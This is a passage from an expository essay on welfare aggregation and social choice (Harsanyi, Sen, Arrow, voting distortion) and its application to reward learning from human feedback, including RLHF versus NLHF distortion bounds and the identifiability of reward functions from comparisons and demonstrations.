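The second step requires the observer to satisfy the independence axiom, a requirement Peter Diamond questioned in 1967. Suppose two patients need the same operation equally badly and the hospital can perform only one. Under the axiom, an observer who is indifferent between treating either patient must also be indifferent between choosing one outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that a patient who never had a chance suffers an additional wrong, which belongs in the description of the outcome. Like the appeal to regret in the Allais case, this reply protects the axiom by making it harder to test.

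### The missing weights

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An observer can give Ben any positive weight and still satisfy every condition, so X, Y or Z could be best. If we triple Ben's utilities and divide his weight by three, the observer's preferences stay the same. We could also multiply each person's utilities by their weight and write the formula as a plain sum. But, as Greaves points out, this doesn't turn weighted utilitarianism into the ordinary kind, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight.

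Even with everyone's utility scale chosen in advance, the observer's preferences may not determine the weights. Coulhon and Mongin show that the weights are unique exactly when, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, describe a case where this condition fails. In a simplified version, a third person's utility is always the sum of the first two. An observer who adds all three utilities gets 2v₁ + 2v₂, which equals 3v₁ + 3v₂ − v₃. So the third person's weight can be 1 or −1, although the observer never goes against a unanimous preference.

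Requiring the observer to treat people alike produces equal weights only if people's utility numbers are already comparable. We can't state this requirement with only one set of preferences, so Coulhon and Mongin consider a rule that turns every possible list of vNM utility functions into a social utility function. If swapping two people's utility functions never changes the result, the weights must be equal. But the rule's result changes if we triple Ben's utilities, though they still represent the same preferences.

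In another argument, from 1953, Harsanyi took the moral point of view to be that of a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in society. Such a person maximises average utility, so everyone has the same weight. (John Rawls later imagined a similar choice, but thought people would want to make the worst position as good as possible.) To choose, however, the person has to compare being Anna under plan Z with being Ben under plan X, which is the comparison between people that we were missing.

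### The objection from Sen and Weymark

Amartya Sen denied that the theorem would support utilitarianism even if we knew the weights, saying that it yields "only linearity". Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up well-being, and Sen saw no reason to think that vNM utility measures it. Weymark formalised the objection.

Suppose two patients, like the cautious one, place chronic pain halfway between death and recovery on their strength-of-preference scales but at 0.9 on their vNM scales. The hospital can either save one from death, leaving her in chronic pain, or cure the other of chronic pain. If the strength-of-preference scales measure well-being, each treatment adds 0.5, and a classical utilitarian is indifferent. The vNM utilities rise by 0.9 and 0.1, so an observer who adds them with equal weights strongly prefers to save the first patient. This observer is adding up a function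 of well-being that flattens out as people become better off, rather than well-being itself. Philosophers call such a view *prioritarian*, because it gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

Harsanyi didn't accept the distinction. He replied that Sen's proposal would have us act as utilitarians while using words that disguised the fact. In an imaginary dialogue that Greaves quotes, Sen has a character defend his well-being numbers by saying that they come from introspection, as Harsanyi's comparisons between people do.

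Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that before the 1940s, "well-being" had no definite meaning beyond an ordering of outcomes, at least for ratios of differences. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise and then asked whether the resulting theory was true, rather than confusing vNM utility with some other quantity that utilitarians had in mind. On her view, the dispute with Sen is only about words.

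This defends Harsanyi better than it justifies losing interest in the dispute. If his conditions hold and we know the weights, we can work out which patient the hospital should treat, whatever we call the numbers. But someone who is confident that the two steps are equally important, and who wants the hospital to be indifferent, will see this as a reason to doubt the conditions.

Fleurbaey and Mongin show which conditions such a person has to doubt. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ. The only relation they assume between each person's well-being and vNM utility is that both rank sure outcomes in the same order. They also assume that the utilitarian's ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference. If the people's interests are sufficiently varied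 and the functions are continuous, each person's well-being must be a positive affine transformation of that person's vNM utility.

To see why, take two people. The utilitarian's vNM utility is some increasing function f of total well-being, because the two rank sure outcomes alike. By Harsanyi's theorem, it is also a sum of one term for each person, so

f(s₁ + s₂) = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂).

If the first person's well-being rises by a small amount, the increase on the right doesn't depend on how well off the second person is. So the increase on the left must be the same wherever the total starts, which makes the graph of f a straight line. The graphs of f₁ and f₂ must then be straight lines too.

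With the two cautious patients, well-being and vNM utility are not affine transformations of each other, so we must give up one of the assumptions. Suppose the utilitarian maximises expected total well-being and leaves the second patient's situation unchanged. Since 0.8 is more than 0.5, he gives the first patient the 80% operation, although she would rather stay in pain and the other patient is indifferent. To respect her caution, he would have to stop maximising an expected value. Some people accept one of these conclusions. Fleurbaey himself has argued that Pareto conditions are doubtful for risky prospects.

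Any observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted sum of the utilitarian's well-being numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that the weights may be unequal, which they regard as a weakness from a utilitarian's perspective. They think measuring well-being is the harder part of the problem, but a hospital choosing between patients needs the weights as much as the measurements.

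### Scaling by range and by variance

One way to choose the weights is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale before adding them. Scaling by *range* gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Scaling by *variance* divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. Both methods give the same result whichever vNM utility functions we start with, because the scaling removes any factor by which we multiplied one person's utilities. But they can disagree with each other:

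| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's utility | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum after scaling by range | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum after scaling by variance | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

Both ranges are already 1, so the first method just adds the numbers, and plan 2 has the largest total. The standard deviations are 0.42 for Anna and 0.5 for Ben. Anna's is smaller because she cares mostly about a single plan, so dividing by the standard deviations gives her utilities more weight, and plan 1 comes out best.

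Each method has a flaw. With variance, the result depends on how finely we divide the options. If the hospital lists a second version of plan 1 that is just as good for both people, Anna's standard deviation rises to 0.475 and Ben's falls to 0.49. This changes the winner from plan 1 to plan 2, which now has the higher sum, 2.25 against 2.11.

Adding copies of a plan doesn't affect scaling by range, but adding a bad plan can change which plan it chooses. In the earlier example, it chooses Y from X, Y and Z. Suppose there is also a plan W that is as bad as Z for Anna, and so bad for Ben that the step from W to X is twice the step from X to Z. Ben's scaled utilities for X, Y and Z become 0.67, 0.83 and 1, while Anna's stay the same. The sums are now 1.67, 1.43 and 1, so X is chosen. Although nobody wants W, adding it cuts Ben's influence over the choice among the other plans to a third of what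 it was.

A deeper objection to both methods is that they give a person choosing between life and death the same influence as one choosing between two curtain colours, if the options are spread along their scales in the same way. This may be fair as a voting rule, since it stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it doesn't measure who has more to gain.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

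Plan W changed the choice between X and Y, although nobody's preferences about X and Y had changed. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 rules this out by assumption. The theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking. Such a rule must rank one option above another if everyone prefers the first, and its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*). With at least three options and finitely many people, the only rules that satisfy these conditions make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

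The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". In 1970, Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds if we use vNM utilities, which contain more information than rankings, but make no comparisons between people.

Independence means that society's ranking of X and Y can depend only on people's utilities for X and Y, which are 1 and 0.6 for Anna and 0 and 0.5 for Ben. If we can transform each person's utilities separately, we can turn Anna's numbers into 1 and 0 and Ben's into 0 and 1, or into any other two pairs with the same order. So the rule can use only the fact that Anna prefers X and Ben prefers Y. The additional information in a cardinal utility is about ratios of differences, which require at least three options, and independence prevents the rule from using a third.

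Scaling by range avoids the theorem because it uses people's best and worst options as fixed points, but it violates independence. Nash's solution uses the disagreement outcome as a fixed point. If we can compare people's units directly, we can also avoid the theorem by adding utilities, which satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. Coulhon and Mongin describe a related result that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977. A rule must rank options by the sum of utilities if it treats people alike, satisfies independence and strong Pareto, and keeps the same ranking when we change people's zeros separately and their units together.

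Roberts (2006) warns in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when we can compare both differences and levels of utility between people, the rules that remain must still ignore a range of questions about how utility is distributed.

### How much welfare rankings can lose

Voters usually give rankings, not utilities. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of how much total utility can be lost as a result. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the best option's total utility divided by the total utility of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 4 means that the winner always provides at least a quarter of the best possible total.

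The definition assumes that we can add people's utilities, so researchers have to choose a scale. In the classical version, each voter's utilities are zero or more and sum to 1. With m candidates, the *plurality* rule, which elects the candidate with the most first places, has a distortion of at most m². The winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them has a utility of at least 1/m for their favourite, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². No candidate's average can be above 1, so the best candidate's average is at most m² times the winner's, or 100 times with ten candidates.

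According to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least order m². Rules that choose the winner partly at random can do better, and *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) credits Ebadian and colleagues with one whose distortion grows only as the square root of m.

The *Borda* rule, which gives candidates points for their position in each ranking, has no limit on its distortion. Suppose half the voters rank four candidates ABCD and the other half rank them DBCA, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. B wins with an average of 2 points, ahead of A and D with 1.5 each. But every voter may have a utility of 1 for their favourite and 0 for everyone else, and then B gives no voter any utility. The comparison seems to favour plurality, which few voting theorists like because a minor candidate can easily split the vote.

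The conclusion changes if voters make random errors. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a voter ranks one candidate above another is a logistic function of β times the difference in their utilities (the Bradley–Terry model). A high β means that people choose consistently. Voters then almost never misrank two candidates whose utilities differ greatly, but they sometimes misrank two whose utilities are close, so vote counts carry some information about how much people care.

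Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that when voters rank all the candidates in this noisy way, the Borda rule has a distortion of at most

β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

however many candidates there are. For β = 5, this is about 5.1. The same limit holds for the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. Plurality now does much worse. Its distortion grows at least in proportion to m or to e^β, whichever is smaller, because it still ignores everything except first places.

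### One AI model for many users

Companies that train language models face a similar problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a single reward function to all the comparisons, then train the model to produce responses with high reward. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average utility this method can lose when users want different things. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility, again in the worst case.

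Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and there are many possible responses. About 2.5% of users have a utility of 1 for a special response and 0 for the rest. The others have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the rest. When the special response is compared with another, the small group chooses it 99% of the time, while the large group is nearly indifferent and chooses the other response slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every response wins half of its comparisons with any other.

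The special response has an average utility of 0.0247, and the others have 0.0098. But the comparisons look like coin tosses, so no method can tell which response is special, however many users take part. A method that guesses will almost always choose one of the others and lose a factor of about 2.5. In general, the unavoidable factor is

D = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If each user makes several comparisons, a clever method might detect the small group from patterns in individual users' answers. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that hardly ever chooses a response which loses to all the others.

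A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this limit. It treats training as a game between two models, in which each tries to produce the response that users prefer, and it looks for an equilibrium. The payoffs are margins of victory in users' comparisons, so nobody has to fit a reward function. The proof is short. Over the permitted range of utilities, the chance that a user prefers a response with utility x to one with utility y satisfies

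chance − ½ ≤ (β/4)x − [σ(β) − ½]y,

where σ is the logistic function. The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality also holds for averages over users and responses. In equilibrium, the NLHF model wins at least half the time against every permitted alternative, including the best one. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best model's average utility is at most (β/4)/[σ(β) − ½] times that of the NLHF model, and this ratio equals D.

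RLHF does worse. Its fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, which here means the share of comparisons each response wins. The table also distinguishes between training with and without a limit on how far the model's response probabilities can move from their starting values. Developers usually impose this limit through a *KL penalty*.

| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
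|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |
| NLHF | D | D |
| RLHF | Between about β (for large β) and D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential loss arises when most comparisons involve a response that the trained model can't use. For example, suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all users have utilities of 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. One user in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often, about 2.5 times in 10,000 against 2.2 for a, because the few users who prefer b almost always choose it.

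If almost every comparison is against c, the fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a. This does no harm if the model can produce c. But if the original model almost never produces c, the limit prevents training from changing that, so training can effectively only shift the model between a and b. RLHF moves it towards b, although a's average utility is about 500 times b's. NLHF avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparisons between a and b, however rare they are.

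This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be when the two match. If developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed β. The results also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting the same kind of single score to users' votes. Even with independently drawn pairs, another model may give the average user roughly β times as much utility as the top-ranked one.

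A language model can also produce many near-copies of a response, which is a problem for the classical bounds because they grow with the number of options. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead assumes that a person's utility is a linear function of a response's features, which makes the measure robust to duplicates.

All these results assume that utilities can be compared between people. In the analysis of RLHF and NLHF, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same β, so the randomness in people's choices sets the common unit. Two users may have equally strong preferences, but one compares responses carefully while the other clicks quickly and makes more mistakes. With a common β, the second user's mistakes count as evidence of weaker preferences.

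## What human feedback reveals about a reward function

When developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons, they treat mistakes as evidence of how much people care, even if only one person gives the feedback. A patient could show a care program what she wants by comparing courses of treatment, choosing between risky plans, or making the decisions herself while the program records them. Each kind of data is compatible with a different set of reward functions, however much of it she provides.

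### States, rewards and returns

Many tasks take several steps, so designers of AI systems usually give numbers to steps and not just to final outcomes. At each step the world is in some *state*, the system takes an action, and the world moves to another state, perhaps by chance. A *reward function* gives each step a number R(s, a, s′), which can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The *return* of a whole course of events is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

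G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policies have the highest expected return. The return therefore serves as the vNM utility, and the outcomes are whole sequences of events.

Suppose a patient leaving hospital can go straight home, which has a reward of 4, or spend a month in a rehabilitation clinic first. Moving to the clinic is tiring and has a reward of −1, but going home from there healthy has a reward of 10. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return of going to the clinic first is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the clinic is better.

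### Potential shaping

Different reward functions can produce the same returns. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, with 0 for any state in which the course of events ends. *Potential shaping* changes the rewards to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The table shows how the patient's rewards change if the clinic has a potential of 10, and then if the hospital also has a potential of 2.

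| | Original | Clinic 10 | Clinic 10, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for hospital to home | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reward for hospital to clinic | −1 | 8 | 6 |
| Reward for clinic to home | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *Return of going straight home* | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| *Return of going by the clinic* | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The clinic's potential moves the benefit of rehabilitation from the day she leaves the clinic to the day she arrives. Arriving adds 0.9 × 10. Leaving a step later subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 0.9 × 10, so the return stays the same. Every potential along the way cancels like this except the starting state's, which lowers all returns from that state by the same amount, so the clinic is still better by 4. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

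### What each kind of data determines

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function would leave various kinds of data exactly the same, however much data a person gave. It assumes that we know the discount factor and how the environment works.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that the patient's preferences over all lotteries whose outcomes are complete courses of events determine the return up to positive affine transformations. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number a multiplies all returns by a. Potential shaping with a potential of −b at every starting state adds b to all returns. The potential must be the same at every starting state because she may also compare courses that begin in different states. Skalse and colleagues prove that her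 preferences over lotteries determine the reward function up to these two changes, apart from the rewards of steps that can never happen.

If she compares only whole courses and makes no errors, we learn how she ranks them. Any strictly increasing transformation of the *returns* preserves this ranking, but a strictly increasing transformation of the *rewards* may not. Suppose one treatment gives two months of moderate improvement, with a reward of 3 each month, and another gives one month of great improvement, with a reward of 5, then a month with a reward of 0. The returns are 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 and 5, so the steady treatment is better. If we square each reward, the single months keep their order (0, 9, 25), but the returns become 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 17.1 and 25, so the other treatment now looks better. Squaring the returns instead gives 32.49 and 25, which preserves the original order.

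Comparisons of longer courses can therefore rule out numbers that fit every comparison of single steps. How much they rule out depends on the environment. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a person can repeat either of two actions, which have rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. With γ at 0.9, taking the first action twice has a return of 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. If the person is indifferent between these, the second reward must be 1.9 times the first, and only the unit can be chosen freely. Exchanges with home help gave a scale for physiotherapy in the same way. In another example, only one step has a nonzero reward. Any positive number for that step gives the same ranking, so error-free comparisons determine only its sign.

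*Demonstrations* are records of what a person does when she makes the decisions herself. If the patient always makes the best choice, she goes to the clinic. That would still be the best choice if going straight home had a reward of 7.9 or −1,000. Even concluding that the clinic is better than going home requires assuming that she would sometimes take each of the best actions. Otherwise, her behaviour would also fit a reward of zero for everything, since all actions would then be equally good.

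Her demonstrations are more informative if she sometimes makes mistakes, and makes worse mistakes less often. In a common model, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to β times its expected return, assuming she chooses well afterwards. With β at 0.5, she goes to the clinic 88% of the time, which is possible only if the two expected returns differ by 4.

The table gives the main results. It leaves out the rewards of steps that can't happen. In the rows for feedback with errors, we assume β is known.

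| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of stretches of any length, with logistic errors | None |
| Comparisons of complete courses, with logistic errors | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
| Preferences over lotteries of complete courses | The same shaping, and multiplication by a positive number |
| Error-free comparisons of complete courses | At least the changes for lotteries, and more in some environments |
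| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | Multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |
| Demonstrations with logistic errors | Any potential shaping, and any change that preserves each action's average reward in each state |
| Error-free demonstrations | Any change that preserves the best actions in each state |

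Demonstrations reveal only average rewards because the person has to act before she knows the outcome. Suppose an operation has a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails, and it succeeds 80% of the time. Its average reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Rewards of 5 for success and 0 for failure have the same average, so her demonstrations fit both pairs equally well.

This does no harm while the success rate stays at 80%. But suppose the operation succeeds 95% of the time at another hospital, and the alternative treatment has a reward of 6. With the original rewards, the operation is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so she should have it. With the substitute rewards, it is worth 4.75, so she should not. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits all the demonstrations from the first can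 give that action any average reward in the second.

The proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens next. The problem disappears if we assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, but then we can't represent a patient who cares how the operation turns out unless we add her later condition as a further state. Another remedy is to collect data in several environments. If we could learn that the operation is worth 4 at the first hospital and 8.5 at the second, we would have two equations whose only solution is 10 and −20.

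### Why errors carry information

It may seem odd that comparisons with errors determine more than perfect ones. The reason is that the error rates in the Bradley–Terry model depend on differences in utility. The chance that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(A) − u(B)])),

which we can rearrange as

log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = β[u(A) − u(B)].

The left-hand side is the *log-odds*, which we can calculate from how often she chooses each option. Suppose the first patient, whose utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1, compares sure outcomes in this way with β = 10:

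| Comparison | Difference in utility | Log-odds | How often she chooses the better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and chronic pain | 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Chronic pain and death | 0.9 | 9 | 99.988% |
| Recovery and death | 1 | 10 | 99.995% |

The first two log-odds show that the step from death to chronic pain is nine times the step from chronic pain to recovery, so chronic pain has a utility of 0.9. The third provides a test of the model, because it should equal the sum of the first two if the model is right. If she never made a mistake, all three frequencies would be 100%, and we would learn only her ranking.

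If we know β, we can calculate the differences, and only a constant is free. If we don't, we could double all her utilities and halve β without changing any frequency, so the utilities are unique only up to positive affine transformations. For a reward function, we can even find the constant by asking a person to compare a single step with nothing happening, which has a return of 0. The log-odds of that comparison are β times the reward for the step, which is why the first row of Skalse and colleagues' results leaves nothing free.

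Debreu had shown in 1958 that choice frequencies can determine a cardinal utility without the logistic formula. His main condition is that if a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, then she chooses a over c at least as often as b over d. Any model in which frequencies rise with differences in utility satisfies it, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) is equivalent to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). He also assumed that the options are rich enough to produce every frequency between any two that occur. Together, these conditions guarantee a utility function whose differences are in the same order as the frequencies, and it is unique up to positive affine transformations. In effect, he used frequencies to get the ranking of improvements that Alt had taken as given.

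With only a few options, we need the formula as well as the order. Suppose we kept the patient's frequencies but assumed they follow the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The step from death to chronic pain would then be about six times the step from chronic pain to recovery, giving chronic pain a utility of 0.86. A program using this utility would recommend an operation with an 88% chance of recovery, while a program that assumed the logistic curve would advise against it. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

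### What choice frequencies measure

Someone offered £10 or £9 will hardly ever take the £9. She will also hardly ever choose death over recovery. If she picks the better option 99.99% of the time in both cases, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs the same difference in utility, even though the first difference is trivial and the second is enormous. She almost always takes the £10 because the two sums differ only in amount and are easy to compare, not because the extra £1 matters much to her.

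The model also fails when some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose a traveller chooses a free trip to Paris over one to Rome half the time. She will almost always choose Paris with £1 over Paris alone. Under the model, the log-odds add up, so she should almost always choose Paris with £1 over Rome. But £1 will hardly affect that choice, and she will probably still choose Rome about half the time. No utilities for the three trips fit these frequencies, whatever the value of β.

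Even when the model fits, the log-odds may not measure vNM utility. If a person's errors in comparing sure outcomes depend on how strongly she prefers one to the other, the log-odds measure that strength of preference. For the cautious patient with two equal steps, chronic pain would be at 0.5 on the log-odds scale but at 0.9 on the scale derived from her gambles. To use the log-odds for decisions under risk, we have to assume that the same scale governs both her errors and her gambles.

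The amount of data also limits what we can infer from choices. At the frequencies in the table, a patient who compared chronic pain with death even 1,000 times would most likely make no mistakes, and her answers would fit any sufficiently large difference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that large-scale feedback on language models typically contains each comparison only once, which makes it hard to infer the strength of preferences from choices alone.

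Developers treat judgments of different pairs as if they were repetitions of the same comparison. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a polite response and a curt one, and people choose the polite response in 731 of them. The fitted reward difference between polite and curt responses is then the same as if one person had judged a single pair 1,000 times and chosen the polite response 731 times. But the same count would result if 73.1% of people always preferred the polite response and the rest always preferred the curt one. In that case, the frequency measures how common the preference is but not how strong it is.

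### Comparing results and comparing decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which error-free comparisons of results can't show which action is best. A safe action has a reward of 0. A risky action has an even chance of a win, with a reward of 11, or a loss, with a reward of −10. Its expected reward is 0.5, so the risky action is better. If the win had a reward of 9, the expected reward would be −0.5, and the safe action would be better. But in both cases, a person comparing results would prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss.

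Knox and colleagues explain this using utility theory, in which comparisons of outcomes determine only an ordinal utility and a cardinal utility requires preferences over lotteries. The hospital's designers had the same problem when they knew only the patient's ranking. If people judge only how things turned out, their judgments don't reveal their attitudes to risk, even when the events they judge involve people acting under uncertainty.

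They propose assuming that people compare *decisions*. They model a person as preferring the stretch of events with less regret, where the regret of an action is how far its expected return falls short of the best available. When the win has a reward of 11, taking the risk has no regret, even if it ends in a loss, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5, so the person prefers the losing gamble to the safe result. When the win has a reward of 9, she prefers the safe result.

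They prove that such preferences, over all stretches of a given length, determine which policies are best even if the person makes no errors. Knowing which policies are best is less than knowing a cardinal utility. In the example, any reward above 10 for the win leads to the same answers, so we still couldn't tell whether she would take the risk with a 40% chance of winning.

Knox and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare stretches of a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted their answers better than the sum of rewards did, and it also led to better policies. But the game had no chance events, so the results don't show how people judge good and bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training and the wording of the question influence which they do. For example, someone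 comparing two medical records may prefer the one where the patient survived a reckless operation if she is judging the result, or the one where the patient died after a sensible operation if she is judging the decision. A developer who is wrong about which she was judging will learn the wrong rewards.

Comparisons by the sum of rewards have other gaps that do not depend on risk. Developers usually ask people to compare stretches of the same length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both sums equally, so the choices and even the error rates stay the same. But the constant can reverse the best policy. Suppose a clinic's program should have a reward of −1 for each day until a patient is well enough to leave, so that it helps her recover quickly. If the learned reward is 2 higher, the program gets +1 a day, and its best policy is to keep her there forever. Skalse and colleagues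 avoid this problem by including comparisons between stretches of different lengths.

If each stretch has only one step, we can't learn the discount factor from the comparisons either. With γ at 0.9, the patient leaving hospital should go to the clinic, which has a return of 8 compared with 4 for going home. With γ at 0.4, the clinic's return is −1 + 0.4 × 10 = 3, so she should go home. We therefore can't work out where she should go from comparisons of single steps. According to Knox and colleagues, the best-known uses of human feedback for language models all compare single steps, with a whole response counting as one step.

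### Error-prone choices between lotteries

The direct way to learn a vNM utility is to ask for choices between lotteries. People are inconsistent about these too. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent only about 75–85% of the time on average. Their method allows for this by assuming that a person adds a random error to each lottery's expected utility and chooses the lottery with the higher total. With errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the chance that she chooses W over Y is again logistic:

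P(W over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[EU(W) − EU(Y)]/σ)).

A large σ means frequent mistakes, and 1/σ has the same role as β.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose we ask the first patient about two operations on many occasions. She refuses the one with an 80% chance of recovery 88% of the time, and accepts the one with a 95% chance 73% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and 1. If c is her utility for chronic pain, then

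c − 0.8 = 2σ and 0.95 − c = σ.

Adding the equations gives 0.15 = 3σ, so σ is 0.05 and c is 0.9. If she had made no mistakes, her answers would have shown only that c is between 0.8 and 0.95. She is not unusually careless, since if we asked her twice about the 80% operation, she would give the same answer both times with a probability of 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%.

Here the stated probabilities provide a scale for measuring utility, which comparisons of sure outcomes lack. We also depend less on the logistic formula. As long as her errors are equally likely in either direction, she will accept an operation half the time when its chance of recovery is exactly c, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

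For sums of money, Chen and Liu use *maximum likelihood* to find the utility function u and the σ that make the observed choices most probable. They require u to be increasing and concave with a limited slope, and they set its ends at 0 and 1. The choices depend only on the utilities of amounts that appear in the lotteries, so at least one of the best-fitting functions consists of straight lines between those amounts. Dividing the utilities by σ makes the search a convex problem, so standard software can find a global optimum. The choices determine only the ratio of u to σ, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but fixing the ends of the scale lets us separate the two.

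Two conditions together guarantee a unique best fit of this kind:

- The comparisons must provide at least as many independent equations as there are unknown numbers. For the patient, the unknowns are c and σ, and the two operations provide two equations. A thousand questions about the 80% operation would provide only one.
- Some permitted utility function must give the lotteries she chose, taken together, a higher total expected utility than the ones she rejected. Otherwise, the best fit has an infinite σ, which means that her choices look like coin tosses.

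Too few mistakes are also a problem. If some permitted utility function agrees with every choice, the fit keeps improving as σ shrinks towards zero, so Chen and Liu have to set a lower limit for σ. Such perfect agreement can easily occur with a short questionnaire, and the answers then restrict the utilities only through inequalities, as error-free answers do.

Chen and Liu prove that under certain conditions on the lotteries, the estimate approaches the true utility function, at a rate that depends partly on how finely the payouts cover the range of amounts. They also tested the method on a simulated person and used the estimated utilities to choose investments. The results supported the theory, and the assumptions about the function's shape made the method more efficient than one that used the choices alone. But they generated the simulated choices from the kind of model the method assumes.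 A real person might weight probabilities as in the Allais case, and the method would then wrongly treat the weighting as part of her utility function.

### Other evidence of strength

People who compare responses from a language model rarely choose between lotteries, and making them do so would be expensive. Kaufmann and colleagues instead look for evidence of how strong a preference is in what ordinary comparisons already provide, such as how quickly the person answered or whether other people agreed. Quick answers often indicate strong preferences. But some people are slower than others, and long responses take longer to read, so a two-second answer doesn't always indicate the same strength of preference.

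Their method, ResponseRank, therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as all those by one person. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, so an answer that took 1.2 seconds goes above one that took 2.3 seconds. It then trains the reward function so that the differences in reward tend to follow this ranking. An artificial item with a difference of zero goes at the bottom, which encourages the preferred response in every pair to get the higher reward. A comparison with a difference of s ranks above this item with probability

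e^s / (e^s + 1),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A group with only one comparison therefore contributes exactly what it would in ordinary training.

Rankings of utility differences can in principle determine a cardinal utility, as Alt showed, and as Suppes and Winet also showed. In simulations, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry method's performance with 61–83% as much data, and it recovered the sizes of the utility differences better. But the simulations generated response times from the utility differences, so they couldn't show whether real response times measure the strength of a preference.

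A test on real data gave mixed results. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a collection of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers in which four people judged each pair of responses. They then scored the trained reward functions on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2:

- With agreement among the four people as the sign of strength, the score was 3.0 percentage points higher than with the Bradley–Terry method, and it took about 30% fewer pairs to match that method's final score.
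- With people's own statements that a preference was slight or clear, the score was 0.6 points higher, which was not statistically significant.
- Response times did poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the crowdworkers also had to rate and explain their choices, which took extra time.

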